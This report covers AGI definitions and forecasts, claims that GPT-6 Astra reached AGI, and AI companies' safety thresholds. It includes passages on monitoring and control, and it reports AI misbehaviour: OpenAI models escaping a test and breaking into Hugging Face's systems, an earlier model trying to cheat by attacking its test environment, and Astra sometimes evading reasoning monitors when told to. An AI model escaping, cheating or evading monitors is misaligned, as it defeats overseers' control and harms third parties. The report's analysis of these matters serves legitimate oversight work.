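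Forecasts also depend on how much forecasters expect AI to speed up AI research. Someone who expects each improvement in AI to speed up research further will give an earlier date for AGI than someone who expects a shortage of chips to limit the acceleration. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is compatible with either view.

Finally, forecasts of transformative AI depend on how quickly a capable system would change the economy. Slow adoption could add decades to these forecasts, but it makes no difference to forecasts of what AI can do, such as those of HLMI.

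### How to read a published date

A headline such as "Experts expect AGI by 2050" has to be spelled out before it is useful. For the institute's panel, it would mean roughly that in spring 2026 the median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI beats top professionals at every desk job. If that happened, the median expert thought it was as likely to happen before 2050 as after.

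The best place to start is the resolution criteria or the exact survey question, because the word "AGI" may not appear there at all. Readers should check whether the date is for when something becomes feasible or for when it happens. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* adds two checks: whether the forecast assumes that no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown comes first, and whether people are reporting their own impression or adjusting it towards what their colleagues think. Such adjustments make a group look more unanimous than it is.

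When a forecast was made matters almost as much as the date it predicts. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still took their main expert estimate, 2047, from the 2023 survey, whose respondents had answered before AI agents were of much practical use. Forecasters' record on short-term, measurable questions is also worth checking. If by early May AI had almost reached the level a group forecast for December, the group's forecast for 2050 deserves less trust, though it may still be right.

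A range is more informative than a single year, but published ranges are often too narrow. When the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the right answer about future AI, many gave ranges so narrow that at most half could be right. Readers can also easily overlook the early end of a range. The institute's experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, again assuming that it comes before 2100. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that it does gives about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. This forecast is based on one of the strictest definitions in use and comes from a group that has mostly underestimated AI so far.

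## Had AGI arrived by late 2026?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model with the near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, in September 2026, the company's president and the chief executive of Nvidia both announced that AGI had arrived. Most published forecasts still put it years away. Neither executive defined AGI, so nobody could check the claim as stated. Depending on the definition, the answer ranges from "yes, since about 2023" to "not yet", and for several definitions nobody has run the test.

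### What the executives said

Only days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast interview quoted by the Australian magazine Information Age. He thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring its arrival would not matter. Yet at a preview of Astra for important customers, he said he expected the model to invent new things that matter and called this "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

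Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at a press briefing on 3 September. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition and closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

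This was a personal belief, and OpenAI did not formally declare AGI. Asked at the briefing about a formal declaration, Brockman said the term was no longer a contractual trigger, as it had been in an agreement with Microsoft. According to a report that Siegler quotes, he instead called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The opening of OpenAI's written announcement calls Astra the smartest and best-aligned model in the world and lists its test scores, but doesn't call it AGI.

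Brockman was also vaguer before the launch. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that "we're into the AGI era now", but that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" could be the previous one, Astra or the next. The Next Web's headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) is therefore fair to Brockman, but "OpenAI declares AGI" would have been inaccurate.

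On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" on X, credited Astra, and promised 400,000 more of the chips Nvidia sells, as reported in The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Huang had said much the same in March, before Astra existed as a product. Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) covered that claim, which relied on the idea of an AI that could run a billion-dollar company. Huang didn't think an AI could run Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026). The San Francisco shop that an AI managed lost money. On an earnings call for the quarter that ended in August, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. That statement is hard to interpret, because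 AGI is supposed to be general.

Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. OpenAI has one too, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. These incentives are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that the claim is false. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, which doesn't obviously help the company sell its models.

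### The case that AGI already exists

The best-known argument that AGI exists dates from 2023, three years before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

Musser explains that developers train a language model to predict the next word, a task that draws on a wider range of knowledge than playing chess does. Predicting the next word in a chemistry textbook requires some chemistry, and predicting it in a detective story requires some understanding of motives. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can go on to an open-ended range of other tasks.

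Some people with brain damage can't speak or understand words but can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning as cleanly as humans do, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak.

This is a good argument that language models are general, but it shows little about how well they do things. Anyone who accepts it as proof of AGI should think that Astra was not the first AGI. The same applies to anyone persuaded by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who argued in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* that AGI already existed.

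Brockman's case for Astra rests mainly on its ability to use a computer. In the Stratechery interview, he describes the previous two years as a "connector era", when AI could operate a program only if somebody had written software to link the two. A model that can read the screen and use the mouse and keyboard can, in principle, operate anything an office worker can. That greatly increases the range of tasks it can attempt, but Astra's test results are less reassuring. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

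The interviewer suggests a different requirement, that an AGI should keep learning after its training ends, whereas current models mostly write notes for themselves. Brockman considers this a detail as long as the system can learn from its user and adapt, and he says notes work far better than researchers expected two years ago. He adds that some of the instructions OpenAI wrote during the year to teach models its way of working now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods by itself. This is a company executive's account rather than a test result, but it is relevant evidence because an AGI should be able to work out a sensible procedure without instructions.

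There is still little reason to date AGI to this model. Willison (2026) reported on launch day that Astra scored 61 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did better on Epoch AI's index, so even if AGI did arrive around September, the two indexes point to different companies as its builder.

### What the critics think is missing

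Walsh said he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, because models perform unevenly. But a few such failures would rule out AGI only under a definition that allows no gaps. OpenAI's charter requires only "most" valuable work, which a machine could do even if it couldn't play some playground game.

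Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definitions themselves. She told Information Age that OpenAI's charter treats economic value as the measure of intelligence, although markets and institutions decide what counts as valuable and may not include care or ethical judgement. She finds OpenAI's other wording, "generally smarter than humans", no easier to measure. She concludes that Astra has not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her premise is persuasive, but it implies that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI.

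Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would be much smaller than today's models, learn better from far less text, and answer simple questions without enormous computing power. This applies Chollet's idea of efficient learning to a model's entire training, which the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out. Bach may well be right that a better design is possible. But if a machine can do a job or cause harm, how efficiently it learned matters little to an employer or a security agency.

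Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that it is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do on his own. He was presumably referring only to the work he has given it. His more important complaint is that Astra lacks a creative spark.

### Astra and the older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed over several decades. The society is linked to the conference and journal of the research community that first adopted the term "AGI". It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

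Some of the proposals are much older than language models. Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in 1950. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, machines have to be able to do the jobs people are paid to do.

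In its comparison, the society cites evidence from earlier GPT models, rather than a test of Astra, for both the imitation game and the Lovelace test. It acknowledges that Astra has not been directly tested on several other proposed parts of general intelligence either. Astra is software, so it would need a robot body to take the coffee test.

The direct evidence is mostly benchmark scores, some of which OpenAI reported itself. Astra got 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, and 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. A low score can still be better than most people's, since hardly anyone could answer half the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The scores show that Astra is very capable, but without human results for comparison, they don't show how it ranks against people.

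The society counts an ability towards the claim about Astra only if Astra itself has it, which affects much of the later evidence. For example, within days of the launch, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only turned it into a form that a computer could check. The combined achievements of several systems show the state of the field, and they might amount to AGI even if no single system does.

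### Eight tasks out of ten

The society also included a test that Marcus had mentioned in his reply to Huang. In December 2024 Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They describe four tasks as possible for ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Going by the order of their list, these are:

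- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; do the same for a new novel; write engaging, accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

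Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks on the list by the end of 2027, in which case Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges decides, which may take months. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but they may not build ten completely separate systems. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it, as long as it would need only modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The list leaves out physical tasks.

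Only six of the tasks are at or below the level of an ordinary expert, so a system must also complete at least two from the hardest group to pass. A machine that matched adults at everything adults do, and lawyers and programmers at their own jobs, would score six and fail. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The consultancy also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop the definition behind the AGI Score and then switched to the bet.

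The accusation is only partly right. Marcus did apply the harder of two standards he had endorsed, but he didn't invent that standard to exclude Astra. He and Brundage published the bet more than 20 months before Astra came out and nearly a year before the AGI Score. An optimist and a sceptic also agreed on the bet's wording in advance, which is an unusual strength.

When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks (quoted in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*). Two of them now look close to being achieved. Astra learned the small games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people, although the task covers "almost any new video game", including far richer ones. Astra also formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, the kind of conversion the tenth task requires. One proof isn't enough, because the clarified rules for that task suggest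 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with success on all of them. The books and screenplays will be harder to settle, because the judges will have to agree on what deserves a Pulitzer.

### What the mathematical proofs add

Mathematics provided the most striking evidence of 2026, but much of it came from models that the public couldn't use at the time.

| 2026 | Result | AI system | Public at the time? |
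|---|---|---|---|
| August | Ten results on problems with no main progress for at least a decade | Internal version of Astra | No |
| September | Better result on the gaps between prime numbers | Astra, which helped | Released that month |
| September | Solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | Internal OpenAI model, more capable than Astra | No |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, working with a mathematician | Unclear |

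OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten results in August. Willison (2026) points out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The ten solutions would suggest a dependable system if they came from 12 attempts, but largely luck if they came from 1,000.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a different kind of case because it is too famous for anyone to say that the AI's developers picked an obscure problem that suited it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had found a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof checkers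 to confirm that every step was valid. One week earlier, forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, according to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The proof weakens Goertzel's complaint about creativity, at least if the complaint applies to AI in general. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so Claude did more than speed up work its user could easily have done alone. It is harder to say how much of the creativity was Claude's, because Alpöge also worked on the proof.

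The proof is weaker evidence of generality. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which alarms him because that includes making better AI. Much ordinary work has no such test, so a system can be better than every living mathematician at some problems and still write a report that its manager has to rewrite. In the same month as the proof, no model in Epoch AI's office trial met the standard for an employee.

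The unreleased models also make it harder to judge whether AGI "exists", because public evidence mainly covers released systems and could be several months behind what the companies have. When Brockman presented Astra to reporters, or within days of that, OpenAI had a stronger model that outsiders couldn't test. That model might also be better at office work, or it might only be better at mathematics, and one proof isn't enough to tell which.

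### How each definition fares

In the table below, "unmet" means that the evidence suggests current systems fall short. "Untested" means that nobody has published the necessary result, or that the definition is too vague to test.

The verdict on OpenAI's charter is open to challenge, because Epoch's few tasks can't represent the whole economy. But a system that outperformed humans at most valuable work should have produced at least one piece of work Epoch would accept. The charter also defines AGI as "highly autonomous", which is hard to reconcile with a model whose output always needs repair.

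| Definition | Most relevant evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: general language ability | Chatbots could do many tasks that nobody had directly trained them for | Met by 2023 |
| Google DeepMind: Emerging AGI | Morris and colleagues gave the chatbots of 2023 this grade | Met by 2023 |
| Google DeepMind: Competent AGI | Models match professionals on many short tasks but not on whole projects, and there is no agreed task list | Untested |
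| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees | Unmet |
| OpenAI: "generally smarter than humans" | The wording doesn't specify which humans or which tasks | Untested |
| Amodei: "powerful AI" | AI has helped to prove famous conjectures but is unreliable on long assignments | Unmet |
| Karnofsky: transformative AI | AI has had no effect comparable to the industrial revolution | Unmet |
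| HLMI and FAOL: every task or occupation, better and more cheaply | Models still fail many office tasks | Unmet |
| Forecasting Research Institute: beat top professionals in every desk job | No model met Epoch AI's standard in even one workplace | Unmet |
| AGI Score of 100 | GPT-5 scored 57, and no 2026 model has a published score | Untested for current models |
| Google DeepMind: above the human median on all ten faculties | No real system has a published profile | Untested |
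| Chollet: no tasks left that are easy for people and hard for AI | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, but the games are small | Untested beyond such games |
| Metaculus: both AGI questions | No known system has passed all four tests for either question under the exact rules | Untested |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Two tasks look close, and the deadline is the end of 2027 | Untested |

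## How have AI companies tied their commitments to AGI and to specific capabilities?

Until April 2026, Microsoft could have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI was judged to have arrived. OpenAI had also promised to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI, and to help it instead. Neither commitment had a public test that outsiders could apply. The leading AI companies have since adopted frontier safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, whether or not anyone calls the system AGI.

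### The contract with Microsoft

In July 2019, OpenAI needed a great deal of money for computing power. To raise it without having to concentrate on building products, OpenAI decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI later explained that its own board would decide when the company had reached AGI. This protected OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but it left Microsoft dependent on a decision it couldn't control. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which referred to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that such a contract needs a more concrete definition.

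The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft, one of those investors, gained the most, because an impressive demonstration would no longer be enough to end its rights. But the systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, so somebody would still have had to estimate what a new system could earn, and could easily have been wrong by tens of billions of dollars.

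In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, so Microsoft no longer had to trust OpenAI's judgement. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until the panel verified AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI gained too, because the same round of changes let it become a for-profit business and ended Microsoft's right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud contracts, according to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The companies do not appear to have said who would sit on the panel or what test it would apply. In February 2026 they announced only that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged.

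The agreement OpenAI (2026) announced that April relies on dates instead. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley both take this phrase to mean the AGI clause is gone.

Nobody has to declare AGI under the new terms, so neither company can gain by exaggerating or denying it. Microsoft can count on its licence and payments, and it no longer gives OpenAI 20 per cent of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud company. Cloud sales seem to have mattered more than AGI in prompting the new deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that Microsoft feared OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon would breach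 their contract.

The 2019 wording was meant to keep AGI from an investor, which a calendar date can't do. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2029, Microsoft's licence will presumably cover it. Still, the dates helped both companies avoid a possible dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived. Under the previous terms, formally declaring that would have put Microsoft's exclusive rights in question.

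### The charter's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety precautions. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

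The promise was still in OpenAI's charter in April 2026, when Willison found that the charter had not changed since at least March 2019. OpenAI does not appear to have acted on the promise or withdrawn it.

It would be hard to show that the condition had been met. Metaculus has two median dates for AGI, and only the one for weakly general AI is less than two years away. Both forecasts also cover every developer, so any one project's chance of succeeding by those dates must be lower. OpenAI would then have to judge whether the rival was safety-conscious enough, and it has an obvious reason to say no.

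On a literal reading of the promise, one could argue that OpenAI should already be helping Anthropic, which has leading models and, by METR's estimate, has doubled its pace of progress. A more cautious reading is that the two-year figure is only an example and no outsider can enforce the promise. OpenAI has kept competing, which fits the cautious reading better. The promise may not apply at all if OpenAI's president is right that his company has already reached AGI, because it covers only a project that gets close before OpenAI does.

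Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two narrower promises that depend on what competitors do. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue the same about their own, it will at least match their precautions, delaying if necessary.

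Anthropic therefore promises to slow down in some circumstances, but not to help anyone else win. It also admits it will often lack the information to tell whether those circumstances apply. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, so clear evidence of a long lead would be hard to find.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

In a frontier safety framework, a company identifies a way AI could cause severe harm and works out what ability a model would need to cause it. The company then tests for that ability and plans what to do if a model has it.

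Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a critical level for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind checks for this with "early warning" tests. It also sets a lower alert threshold to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the critical level, the framework recommends stronger security against its theft. An internal body must also accept a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the company releases the model.

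All three companies also have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, since such a system could quickly lead to other dangerous abilities. The table gives one such threshold from each company.

| Company | Threshold | Evidence | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 version) | "Critical": AI produces new generations of models five times as fast, sustained for several months | The observed pace of progress | OpenAI did not specify this in advance |
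| Anthropic (July 2026) | AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Comparison with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, published risk reports with outside review |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | AI has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Early-warning tests and the company's record of its own progress | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or risky internal use |

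If AI doubled a company's progress, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but would be far below OpenAI's. OpenAI also has a lower level, "High". Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on one test for that level, Astra solved 78 per cent of 41 real bugs in research experiments, each of which had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. That was still below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

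Anthropic's threshold is the most precisely worded of the three. It requires the rate of progress to double, not just the productivity of researchers. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled only if Anthropic achieves a gain of roughly 81-fold in a single year.

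Even so, Anthropic has struggled to apply its threshold. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In July it revised the wording to exclude a case in which AI only offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which Anthropic said had "proven difficult to operationalize".

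On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model probably didn't meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the first is about the company's research and the second is about a single model.

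The difference matters because Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed it but no current model has, Anthropic could argue that this requirement doesn't apply yet. However, it had already let METR review the relevant part of its August report, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

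Meeting the threshold also changes less than one might expect, because Anthropic had started some of the required work months earlier. By April it had launched the security research projects in the table. The more demanding safeguards, such as security that could stop the best-equipped states or even Anthropic's own chief executive from misusing a model, are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow them on its own.

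### Astra's "critical" rating

OpenAI's decision about Astra is the clearest case so far of a threshold changing what a company did. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has Critical hacking ability if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

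OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It took these steps before it had proof, which is sensible when a model might be dangerous during testing.

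OpenAI was also responding to an incident in July, when other OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The company gives both the threshold and the break-in as reasons, so it isn't possible to say how much of the delay the threshold alone caused.

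The tests that followed show how much judgement a rating can involve. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different one it had memorised.

OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on more recent flaws and on real software. Experts watched for safety but gave it no ideas. Working with up to 64 helper agents, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took no more than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's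 account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether Astra met the first condition is debatable, since one browser and one operating system are hardly "many" systems. The browser attack fits the second condition better, since Astra started with little more than a goal. OpenAI and Irregular may also have meant different things by "hardened". On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first for any OpenAI model. OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue against the rating, which makes its decision more credible.

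OpenAI had prepared its response less thoroughly than the threshold. After the framework's 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level. OpenAI therefore had to work out many of the safeguards when it already had the model. These included encrypting copies of Astra, testing its behaviour before employees could use it, and initially limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

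If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring needs about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks.

Astra's built-in safeguards performed better in tests than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. When testers gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. These tests left out the additional protections that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later added that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't prove a model will be reliable elsewhere.

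Astra made stronger monitoring necessary, but it also made one monitoring method, reading the model's written reasoning, less dependable. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in that reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

The Critical rating delayed work on the model, used up computing power and restricted who could use its strongest hacking abilities. Axios reports that even the general version went first to a limited set of organisations. The president said at the same launch on 3 September that AGI had arrived, but that remark had no comparable effect.

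### How much can outsiders rely on the thresholds?

Thresholds for specific abilities are easiest to test when the result is easy to check. For example, testers can see whether an attack takes control of a browser, and the browser's makers can confirm the flaw. In biology, OpenAI can't safely have a model make a weapon, so it uses harmless tasks. In one, models predict how mutations affect a protein. OpenAI provisionally set the warning score for Critical ability on this task at 0.60, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but says that choosing the threshold was difficult. Astra scored 0.40.

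Thresholds for automated AI research are even harder to define. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defined a "generational improvement" or said how many months "several" means. It also argues that the threshold comes too late. For example, if progress ran at five times the normal rate for seven months, AI would make almost three years of normal progress before OpenAI had to act.

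The critique proposes stopping development when an independent body judges that METR's 50 per cent time horizon has passed two months of work. If Astra's horizon is about a working week, that is roughly three more doublings away, or about 11 months at the recent pace. This trigger would be much clearer than OpenAI's and would probably come sooner. But METR's measurements are least certain for very long tasks and mostly cover programming, so the horizon would be more useful as a trigger for an outside investigation than as the only reason to stop.

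Another criticism is that the companies judge themselves. Irregular tested Astra, but OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were good enough, based partly on an internal report that they didn't publish in full. According to the same critique, AI self-improvement was the only tracked danger for which OpenAI used no outside evaluators when it released GPT-5.5. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes that framework's new lower thresholds but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement.

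Anthropic's rules on outside review provide a partial check on its decisions. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must publish any major disagreements. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the final decision in most cases, so METR's review could make a bad decision embarrassing but couldn't prevent it.

The companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The February version dropped a commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. In August, OpenAI began rewriting its framework, which mostly dated from 2023, as its models approached or reached the highest thresholds,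 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Some of these revisions were improvements. Anthropic's July change removed an ambiguity, and the company publishes a record of its changes. Companies should update a threshold when they learn that it measures the wrong thing. But a change is more suspicious when a model is close to the threshold, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or wants to avoid an expensive requirement. It would help if companies had to apply both the old and new wording to any model already in testing.

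Competition weakens the commitments further. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had left open the possibility of releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind may also consider what other public models can do when deciding whether a release adds much risk. This is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

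A list of thresholds can also leave out a danger. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises this decision. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. The same persuasive ability could therefore trigger safeguards at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

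The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different gap. OpenAI had a threshold for hacking, but models below the Critical level had already attacked a real company, so the strongest safeguards would have come too late. Astra, the first model to receive the Critical rating, wasn't involved. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, so it hadn't monitored some tests and training runs in which models used tools.

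Thresholds for individual models also do not limit how quickly new ones arrive. Each model might pass its assessment while the time to test the next one keeps shrinking. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in October 2026 that rules about releasing dangerous models might also need to cover the pace of research, and it plans to publish a framework for this by 15 January 2027.

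## How do governments define AGI and plan for it?

Governments mostly mention AGI when they want officials to study or prepare for it. When they impose duties on AI companies, they nearly always rely on the computing power used to train a model, which is easier to measure.

### AGI in American official texts

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national AGI programme in November 2024. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds proposed an AGI committee at the Pentagon in *S. 2604* (2025). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal then introduced a bill to give the Department of Energy a role in overseeing advanced AI. In December Congress created a version of Rounds's committee in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan proposed an AGI unit at the Pentagon in an *Amendment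 to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), meant for the next defence act.
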